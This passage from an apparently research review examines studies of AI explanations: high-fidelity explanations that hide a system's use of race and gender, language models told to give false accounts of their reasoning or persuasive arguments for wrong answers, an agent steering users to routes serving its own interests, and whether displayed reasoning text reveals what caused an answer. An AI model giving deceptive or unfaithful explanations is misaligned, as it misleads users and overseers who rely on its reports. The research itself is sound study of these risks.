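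Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a system that did the reverse, using race and gender but ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. They generated three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that gave nearly the same predictions as the system. Each of 41 students saw either the system's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

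| Facts in the rules the students saw | Predictions reproduced | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Real rules: race and gender, but not jail terms or missed court dates | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between one in ten and at least seven in ten is too large to attribute to chance. The students had also read a notice that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

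The explanation that mentioned race and gender alongside more acceptable facts did about as badly as the real rules. The students' written reasons fit this result, since most depended on whether race and gender appeared. The students were good at spotting an objectionable factor in an explanation, but a developer can defeat that check by leaving the factor out.

Computer scientists call the share of predictions that an explanation reproduces its *fidelity*. An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be unfaithful to how the system works. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a system that uses two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. The system answers yes when x₂ is zero or more. The explanation is that it answers yes when x₁ is zero or more, which predicts every answer correctly but names the wrong cause. If x₂ is information the system should not use and x₁ is acceptable,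 the explanation will also mislead people about whether to trust the system.

Real facts are seldom perfectly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out how close the match has to be. An explanation that leaves out the prohibited facts is accurate enough to convince a reader whenever

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

The terms are all error rates:

- L is how often the best unrestricted explanation gets the system's predictions wrong.
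- ε_R is how often the system disagrees with the best model that can't use the prohibited facts.
- ε_A is the extra error that comes from keeping those facts out of the explanation as well.
- ε₊ is the most error the reader will tolerate.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first three are 1%, 2% and 1%. The left side is then 6%, so a misleading explanation exists for any reader who accepts explanations that are right 90% of the time. The condition is easy to meet when other facts stand in for the prohibited ones, as postcodes often do for race. In such cases, demanding higher fidelity offers little protection.

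Explanations that include the objectionable factor can have the opposite effect. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, a loan system that favoured men. Charts showed how each fact about an applicant, including sex, had affected the decision. Two applicants differed only in sex, and only one got the loan.

Among the 438 people who saw charts from existing software tools, those who understood the system better trusted it less (r = −0.28). The relationship was weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. Perceived bias seems to explain it, because understanding had no significant effect on trust once the analysis controlled for perceived bias. In follow-up experiments, Kaufman and colleagues made the charts state each fact's effect more explicitly. People then understood the system better, saw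 more bias in it and trusted it less.

In another experiment, they redesigned the charts so that people noticed less bias, and trust rose slightly even though the system was exactly as biased as before.

### False explanations seen alone and side by side

With language models, researchers can ask for an explanation that is deliberately false, or for an argument that supports a wrong answer.

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, took the first approach. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters using an AI assistant to choose headlines. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, generated the assistant's suggestions in 11 styles. Some suggestions had no explanation, and some gave reasons before or after the headline. One style only claimed that the assistant had thought deeply and considered many possibilities, which is close to a placebic explanation. For others,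 the researchers told the model to give a completely false account of its reasoning.

Participants first rated each response separately on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. The style made no significant difference to any of these ratings (for trust, p = .60), which averaged close to 4 out of 5. Style made a clear difference when participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness. They ranked deliberately false explanations below ordinary ones but above the bare claim of deep thought.

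Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading explanations when they have others to compare them with, but are poor at catching deception in a single response. This is plausible, because a weak reason for choosing a headline may seem good enough until the reader sees a better one. Most people who use an AI assistant see one answer at a time, so the separate ratings are probably closer to ordinary use.

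The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, though. A ranking forces people to put one response above another even when they see almost no difference, while a 5-point scale lets them give both a 4. People may also have trusted some responses more than others, even though the separate ratings didn't differ significantly.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew the model's real reasons for suggesting a headline, so the "ordinary" explanations may have been as unfaithful as the false ones. A model told to invent a false reason may simply produce an odd one. Participants who ranked it lower may have noticed that it was odd without detecting anything about how the model had chosen the headline.

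### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how 1,192 Americans responded to arguments for wrong answers. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could then change their rating. Some people saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation.

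Wrong labels changed how much people believed headlines, and deceptive explanations added a smaller effect in the same direction. The researchers estimated that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.32 points more and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

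For trivia, adding explanations had no significant effect, although wrong labels alone changed beliefs even more than they did for headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less invested in trivia and so don't need an explanation to be convinced. The labels may also have left little room for further change.

They also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs about headlines more than honest ones did, and suggest this may be because false information is more novel. A simpler reason may be that wrong verdicts leave more room for beliefs to change. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't move much further when the system agrees.

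The honest explanations in this experiment were no more faithful than the deceptive ones, because neither kind played any part in producing the verdict. The researchers chose the verdict first and then had GPT-3, a model from 2020, justify it by completing the sentence "This is true because..." or "This is false because...". The experiment therefore shows the effect of arguing for a wrong conclusion, but not the effect of misreporting what caused a verdict.

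Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, report the results on news headlines again and give more attention to logic. They call an explanation logically valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was true. One headline falsely claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The system called the headline true, with the explanation that the organisation was launching a bus tour for a different campaign. This explanation is invalid because the bus tour could be real even if the event was not. Another headline correctly reported that President Biden had visited US troops in Poland. The system called it false, with the explanation that Biden had never visited troops there. This explanation is valid but untrue.

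People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = .02). When the explanation argued against a true headline, its validity made no significant difference (p = .13), though invalid explanations were estimated to be more persuasive.

This is modest evidence that readers notice bad logic. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid arguments were about different headlines, and some false headlines are easier to believe than others. The analysis also treated all ratings as independent, although they covered only 28 headlines, which makes the p-value smaller than it should be.

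Knowledge and reflective thinking did little to protect people. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to question their first answer, made no significant difference to the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But this knowledge was self-reported, and people who know little about a subject may overrate what they know.

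The problem persists with newer models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory. People were not inherently less susceptible to being misled than to being informed. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading arguments.

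In these experiments, telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote one. The conversations were intended to persuade, so the results may overstate the effect of a short explanation that comes with an ordinary answer.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) asked more than 200 people to rate their trust in AI answers that came with explanations. Some of the answers were wrong but had persuasive explanations. About 65% of the time, participants said they based their trust on the explanation. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones on a scale that went up to 7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

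People who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with average trust of 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Participants also trusted right answers more than wrong ones when the questions were easy, and when they were about mathematics or law.

The near-identical figures cover only answers for which participants said they relied on the explanation. People who spot an error will probably say they relied on their own knowledge, so those who name the explanation are mainly people who missed the error. This selection can't fully account for the similarity, because participants named the explanation equally often for right and wrong answers. Across all answers, whatever participants relied on, trust was about 0.37 points higher when the answer was right, so participants as a whole had a slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

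### What readers can and cannot see in an explanation

Readers can find bad logic or irrelevant material by comparing an explanation with its conclusion, but people who notice such a flaw may still follow the advice. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 people rate ten health statements before and after seeing an AI system's verdict, which was wrong half the time. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw poor explanations, which were vague, off the subject (about cats when the statement was about people) or in support of the opposite conclusion. A third saw the verdict with plausible explanations from ChatGPT.

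Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the verdict when it came alone, 60% when it came with a poor explanation and 69% when it came with a plausible one. In the group with poor explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice. On the statement where that group moved most, 79% moved towards the verdict, so at least a fifth of the group both complained about the advice and moved towards the verdict.

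When the verdict was wrong, plausible explanations misled people the most. For three of the five statements with wrong verdicts, most people in each group had started out with the right answer. After people saw only the verdict, the majority was still right on all three. With poor explanations, the majority was wrong on one, and with plausible explanations it was wrong on all three. Poor explanations were evidently less persuasive because people could see what was wrong with them, but they still misled people. However, the participants had little incentive to be accurate, and might have been harder to mislead if their mistakes had had consequences.

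Comparing a recommendation with an alternative can also expose a weak explanation, as the headline rankings suggest, but how well this works depends heavily on who chooses the alternative. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) had 50 people choose driving routes on maps that showed each route's travel time. After they made their first choice, an AI agent recommended a route that served the agent's own interests and was typically longer. One agent compared its recommendation only with even slower routes. Another gave a long, truthful explanation that covered subjects such as topography and traffic signals but didn't help people choose.

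Each of these two agents got people to change their choice more than 43% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent that flattered users. The rate was 10.7% for an agent that also made a bad recommendation but gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed. Unlike the others, this agent both dropped the argument and made the faster routes obvious. Masters and colleagues recommend that designers help users make their own comparisons. The agent that left out the faster routes illustrates the need for this, because people could have found those routes on the map, but the agent's comparison drew their attention elsewhere.

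Readers cannot tell from the text alone that an explanation gives the wrong cause. Suppose the bar-exam system had explained that a candidate would probably fail because of low grades and a poorly ranked law school. That explanation would have been faithful if the system had used grades and school rank, but it would have been false for the system that Correll and colleagues built. Logic and knowledge of law schools would not help a reader tell the two cases apart, because the words would be the same in both, the grades might really be low, and low grades are a sensible reason to expect someone to fail.

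To tell them apart, users need evidence about how the system treats other cases, such as a white candidate with the same grades. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore different explanations of the bail system, which could include how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it, though six people are too few to show how well this works. Seeing other cases may not be enough. Correll and colleagues showed each participant eight predictions, and no participant worked out the rule.

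## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

Users who cannot see what caused an answer may still be able to judge whether it is right, which is all they need for most everyday questions. A plausible explanation could help by giving them something to check, or it could make every answer seem more likely to be right. Either effect would raise trust ratings and make people agree with the system more often, so experimenters have to measure trust and agreement separately for right and wrong answers to tell the two effects apart.

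### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Suppose half of a system's answers are wrong, and people accept 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which is half of all answers. After the designers add explanations, people accept 60% of all answers. This would be an improvement if they now accepted 80% of the right answers and still only 40% of the wrong ones. But the explanations would have made things worse if people accepted 60% of both, because they would no longer be telling right answers from wrong ones.

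Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) distinguish these outcomes. Both are calculated from the share of right answers that people accept (H) and the share of wrong answers that they accept (F). A higher d′ means people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they accept more answers, whether right or wrong. In the example, d′ starts at 0.51 and then either rises to 1.09 or falls to 0.

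Sensitivity and the criterion both come from a simple model of judgement. Each answer gives the reader an impression of how right it seems. These impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, and the curves usually overlap. The reader accepts any answer that seems right enough to pass a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres.

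An explanation that exposes errors moves the curves apart, while one that makes every answer sound better moves both curves up together. The second effect changes H and F exactly as lowering the threshold would, so a fall in c doesn't show that people have decided to be less strict. They may be as strict as before but find all the answers more impressive.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion that is "too lenient for the stakes". The best criterion for anyone with a d′ above zero is 0 if half the answers are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. It is lower if the system is usually right, and higher if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

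Researchers also have to decide what counts as accepting an answer. When an experiment recorded people's first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases where the first answer differed from the system's, which excludes people who already agreed with it. With first answers, researchers can also calculate either the weight of advice or ratios that compare how often people switch to right and wrong advice. Many experiments don't collect first answers, so their acceptance rates include people who would have given the same answer without help.

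### Trivia questions with explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often 308 Americans accepted right and wrong answers from a fictional AI assistant called Theta. Each person used Theta to help answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources, and each person saw all eight combinations once. Participants were not told during the experiment whether the answers were right.

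The researchers chose an answer, right or wrong, and asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct, so the explanations played no part in producing the answers. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if the person's own final answer matched Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
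| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

(The values of d′ and c follow from the published percentages.)

The negative d′ in the first row means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wrote 32 questions based on two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people without any AI help, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Most people's own guess was therefore wrong, and it matched Theta's answer when Theta was wrong too. People should do better on ordinary questions.

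Kim and colleagues' preliminary study fits this explanation. In it, 16 people used ChatGPT itself to answer questions that the researchers had not chosen for being misleading, and they could ask as many further questions as they liked. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases, and when it was wrong, they still did so in 9 of 13. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, though 13 wrong answers are too few for a precise figure.

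In the main experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. The difference between these increases accounts for the small improvement in d′, but Kim and colleagues did not report that difference as significant, so it may be due to chance. The fall in the criterion is better supported, because the increase for right answers was significant by itself (p = .002).

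Average accuracy across right and wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 47.7% with explanations, but people caught fewer of Theta's errors. When half the answers are wrong, average accuracy can rise because people accept more answers of both kinds, even if they are no better at telling them apart.

People also rated, on a 7-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. People thought wrong answers were justified about as well as right ones, so the explanations gave them little help in telling the two apart.

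Sources, by contrast, reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% while acceptance of right answers rose slightly, and the difference between these changes was significant (p = .002). The rise for right answers was not significant by itself, so the evidence that sources reduce over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that they help people accept right answers. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers back to 76.9%, which undid most of the benefit.

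Much of the benefit seems to have come from reading the sources. When people clicked on at least one, they accepted 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.57. When sources were available but people clicked on none, the figures were 74.8% and 75.8%, and d′ was about zero.

Participants chose whether to click on a source, so those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked. The sources were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant, and they warn that worthless sources could make a response look more trustworthy. Even so, participants who clicked accepted most of the wrong answers.

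People could also spot errors by noticing contradictions within an explanation. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002).

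This comparison is weaker than the others because Kim and colleagues did not vary the contradictions deliberately. They occurred in explanations for only three questions, and people may have found those three wrong answers less believable even without the contradictions. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would have led people to reject right answers too. Still, when an explanation contradicted its own answer, people accepted the answer about 70% of the time.

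Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. After each response, people could write a follow-up question, although they knew nobody would answer it during the experiment. When Theta gave no sources, an explanation reduced the share who wrote one from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong answers. People were no more likely to question an explained answer when it was wrong.

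Part of this fall in follow-up questions is harmless. In a sample of 200 such questions, 28.5% were requests for sources or explanations, which people would have less reason to make after receiving an explanation. Only 14.5% expressed doubt or disagreement, and most of the rest were about related matters. When people saw sources but no explanation, they did ask more often about wrong answers (47.1%) than about right ones (34.4%), which suggests that the sources gave some of them a reason to doubt.

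### Exam problems with four kinds of explanation

Trivia explanations are short, and readers may already have an opinion about the answer. Palod and colleagues instead used problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Their participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems or check the answers themselves. Each person judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong.

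The answers came from DeepSeek-R1. Groups of 25 people each saw one of the following:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning text
- the answer with a summary of that text, written by another model
- the answer with a one-sided, post-hoc explanation of why it was right
- the answer with post-hoc arguments that it might be right and that it might be wrong

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | False trust |
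|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

(The paper's tables differ slightly from one another. Its precision and recall figures imply that people accepted about 53%, 55%, 52%, 58% and 47% of wrong answers, in the same order, with d′ values of 0.19, 0.58, 0.32, 0.46 and 0.54.)

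The figures do not support the abstract's conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning text had a d′ of 0.57, slightly higher than the 0.54 of those who saw both sides. They also accepted far more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones.

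Palod and colleagues also write that only people who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the baseline group. But in their own table, people who saw the summary did both too.

The false-trust ratio is the share of wrong answers among those a person judged right, which equals F ÷ (H + F) when half of the answers are wrong. This ratio is just as hard to reconcile with Palod and colleagues' conclusion. They describe explanations as increasing false trust compared with the baseline, but the ratio was highest for people who saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these people knew too little to judge an answer without help.

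False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can also fall while over-reliance rises. People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the answer alone (58.0% against 54.2%), but their false trust was lower (43.9% against 47.3%) because they also accepted many more right answers. The ratio helps someone judge how far to believe an answer that a user has approved, but it doesn't measure how often users accept wrong answers.

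The paper's significance tests are no kinder to the claim about two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, and compared each group with the group that saw both sides:

- Accuracy, both sides against answer alone: significantly higher with both sides (p = .032).
- Accuracy, both sides against reasoning text: no difference (p = .933).
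- Wrong answers accepted, both sides against one-sided explanation: significantly fewer with both sides (p = .017).
- Wrong answers accepted, both sides against answer alone: no significant difference (p = .156).

The result for accuracy is fragile. Accuracy was 60.4% in one group and 53.1% in the other, and the paper's simpler analysis puts the difference at anywhere from −2.6 to 17 percentage points. The more elaborate model produced a narrower range, which is odd, because allowing for differences between people normally widens the range when each person sees only one kind of explanation. Palod and colleagues made four comparisons of accuracy, and p = .032 would not pass a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take roughly 90 people per group, rather than 25.

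The d′ values are just as uncertain, each with a standard error of about 0.18 even if every judgement is treated as independent. The largest gap in the table, between the reasoning text and the answer alone, is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. The results are therefore consistent with every kind of explanation helping a little and with none of them helping.

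Two-sided arguments differed from the other explanations in the criterion, which measures how ready people are to accept an answer. People who saw both sides were about as ready to accept answers as those who saw the answer alone (−0.19 against −0.18), whereas people who saw reasoning text or a one-sided explanation were readier to accept them. If this pattern holds in larger experiments, two-sided arguments could be the safer choice where wrong answers do serious harm, even if people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are with reasoning text.

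It isn't clear how arguments against an answer would help readers judge it. Palod and colleagues reproduce the arguments for and against one answer, to an integral that the model had solved correctly. The argument for it works through the solution, while the argument against it lists possible errors, such as treating an even function as odd, without showing that the model made any of them. If objections to wrong answers tended to be more specific, that might help readers spot those answers, but this is only a guess because the researchers didn't compare the objections.

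The effect also seemed to depend on how well people knew the problem. Participants who said they couldn't solve it were right 58.9% of the time with the reasoning text, 56.7% with both sides and 46.7% with the answer alone. The order was reversed among those who said they knew the answer immediately, who were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides. Arguments against a correct answer may make knowledgeable people doubt themselves. However, few participants claimed to know the answers, so these figures are rough.

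Participants were poor judges of how well the explanations worked. They said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning texts had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, but a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, from only the problem and the answer. When participants found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly.

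### Better accuracy with fewer errors caught

One-sided explanations lowered the criterion by about the same amount in the two experiments, from −0.61 to −0.86 with trivia and from −0.18 to −0.42 with exam problems. Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a modest improvement in sensitivity.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with more data, in AI models rather than people. Developers often use such models to grade other models' answers. The researchers asked 14 of them to judge 180 answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. They varied the explanation while keeping the image and the answer the same.

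The models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers when given an ordinary justification, down from 42.4% without any explanation. They also rejected fewer right answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%). The average criterion fell by 0.39, meaning the models accepted answers more readily. The change in sensitivity, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was too small to distinguish from zero.

Overall accuracy showed little of this effect, falling by less than two percentage points. For one model, Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose even though it caught fewer errors. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would have made the explanations look harmless, or even useful.

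Cai and colleagues also tested placebic explanations, which looked like explanations but contained nothing specific to the question. These made the models slightly more likely to reject answers, so the presence of an explanation alone can't account for the effect. Explanations taken from a different question made the models much more likely to reject answers. The models evidently responded to whether the text supported the answer, but gave too little weight to whether it matched the image. People may differ from AI models in both respects.

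### When explanations do help

The clearest evidence that explanations can improve people's judgement comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 80 people ten logic questions each, taken from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. ChatGPT-5's suggested answers were right for six questions and wrong for four. One group of 20 saw only the suggestions, and another also saw the model's explanations.

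When the AI was right, people who saw explanations chose its answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people with explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without. Overall, people with explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those without and 60% for the AI itself. Explanations could not have produced this result merely by making people readier to accept the AI's answers, because people would then have found the right answer less often when the AI was wrong.

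Explanations by human experts helped less (55.5% correct), and showing people how likely the model considered each option didn't help (47.0%). With 20 people per group, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the advantage of the AI explanations in overall accuracy was statistically significant (p < .001). The evidence on recovering from the AI's errors is harder to assess because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one of them is probably a copying mistake.

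Cohen and colleagues found that explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones on visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing part of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose significantly after the explanation.

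*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) also reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

One possible reason the results differ between the tasks is that some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. Checking a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder, and readers can't check a claim about the water content of lungs unless they already know the fact or look it up. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they don't help people verify the answer. Cohen and colleagues' results fit that argument,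 but the two tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not directly vary how hard the explanations were to check.

When people can easily check an answer, an explanation may do little to help them judge it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims and chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. With one click on the same page, people could open two documents that the system had relied on. People who saw an ordinary explanation used 76.1% of right verdicts and 39.5% of wrong ones, compared with 72.8% and 35.5% for people who saw no explanation. Sensitivity, which measures how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, was 0.98 in both groups.

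A third group saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain and had a d′ of about 1.03. The groups did not differ significantly in reliance.

In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 57% in the group with ordinary explanations. Explanations seem to have saved people some reading without making their decisions noticeably worse. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most people never opened a source, perhaps because the links led to other websites.

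Sensitivity was much higher in Warren and colleagues' experiment than in the trivia experiment, but easy access to evidence may not be the reason. All participants there could see the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. They also all saw a score for how certain the system was. Those who doubted a verdict could ask for more research, whereas the trivia participants had to commit to the opposite answer.

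### Whether better models give explanations that are easier to check

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a score they call error verifiability. They divide a model's answers into right and wrong, then divide each group by whether a rater could judge the answer correctly without seeing the model's justification. The score is the rater's average accuracy across the four groups after seeing the justification, with each group weighted equally. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but scores only 0.5, the same as guessing.

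Zhu and colleagues tested whether the justifications helped 19 university students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference too small to mean much. After AI models' ratings showed moderate agreement with the students', the researchers used the models as raters for the rest of the study.

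By these ratings, the most accurate of the seven models tended to be among the hardest to check, mainly because raters did worse on their wrong answers. Raters also got worse at catching errors over the training of a single model, Tulu 3.1-8B. They had missed some of its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems when they saw the answer alone. With the justification visible, they caught 71.7% of these errors before a stage of training on preferred responses, and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all responses more fluent and so removes clues that something is wrong.

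Neither rewriting the justifications in a different style nor adding language that reflected the model's confidence helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters improved only when the rewriting used additional information. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare the solution with other attempts at the same problem and point out any inconsistencies. For factual questions, they used the results of an external fact-check, so this method works only when someone has already checked the facts.

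## How people read a model's displayed reasoning

In several of these experiments, researchers chose an answer and asked a model to defend it. Reasoning text is more likely than such a defense to show where an answer came from, because the model writes it before answering and tends to answer more accurately as a result.

Readers can use reasoning text to check whether the steps are true and support the answer, or to try to infer what led the model to give that answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people how seeing an AI system's "thinking process" had affected their trust and decisions. Many described checking the logic, and one wrote that they wouldn't trust an answer if a step was wrong. Others were more interested in what led to the answer, including one who thought the text would show whether the answer "is hiding any context".

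A reader who knows the subject can check the argument in a model's displayed reasoning without knowing anything about the model. Inferring what caused the answer is harder, because the text has to reflect how the model reached the answer, and the reader has to work out how the model used the text.

### What users see

The reasoning shown on screen is often a summary of the model's reasoning text. According to OpenAI's current guide for developers, the company's service does not return the raw text. A model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) before it answers, and developers pay for these tokens but can't read them. They get a summary only if they ask for one, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* People can see the full reasoning text of models they run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain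 of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to work with this text in the company's open model.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, report that in late 2025 ChatGPT and Google's Gemini showed users abbreviated paragraphs of reasoning. They report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed its reasoning, but don't describe in what form.

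A summary of a model's reasoning may omit the real cause of an answer, either because the model never included it in the reasoning text or because the summary left out the sentence that mentioned it.

Users who ask a model why it gave an answer get a third kind of text, a post-hoc commentary. According to OpenAI's guide, models older than GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning text from earlier turns of a conversation by default. When such a model explains its previous answer, it can consult only the visible conversation, not the reasoning it wrote before answering. Newer models keep the earlier reasoning text by default.

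Developers can also change how the displayed text sounds. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed no thinking, emotionally supportive thinking, or thinking that stressed expertise. Their trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its empathy differed between the three versions. Such text contains little argument to check, so it seems to mainly affect how the chatbot comes across.

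### Inferring the cause from the text

Levy and colleagues tested whether people can tell how one sentence of reasoning text leads to another. They used raw text from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 school arithmetic problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, they took these steps:

1. Choose a target sentence in the reasoning text.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave the others as they were.
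3. Have the model write the target sentence again.
4. If the new sentence differs in meaning, count the target as dependent on the deleted sentence.

The researchers turned off randomness in the models' output so that only the deletion could change it. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and they kept only the clear cases.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a problem, the reasoning up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences. The target depended on exactly one of the four, and participants were also shown, as a hint, how the target would begin without that sentence.

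One problem was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asked how many metres he runs in total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose between these earlier sentences:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

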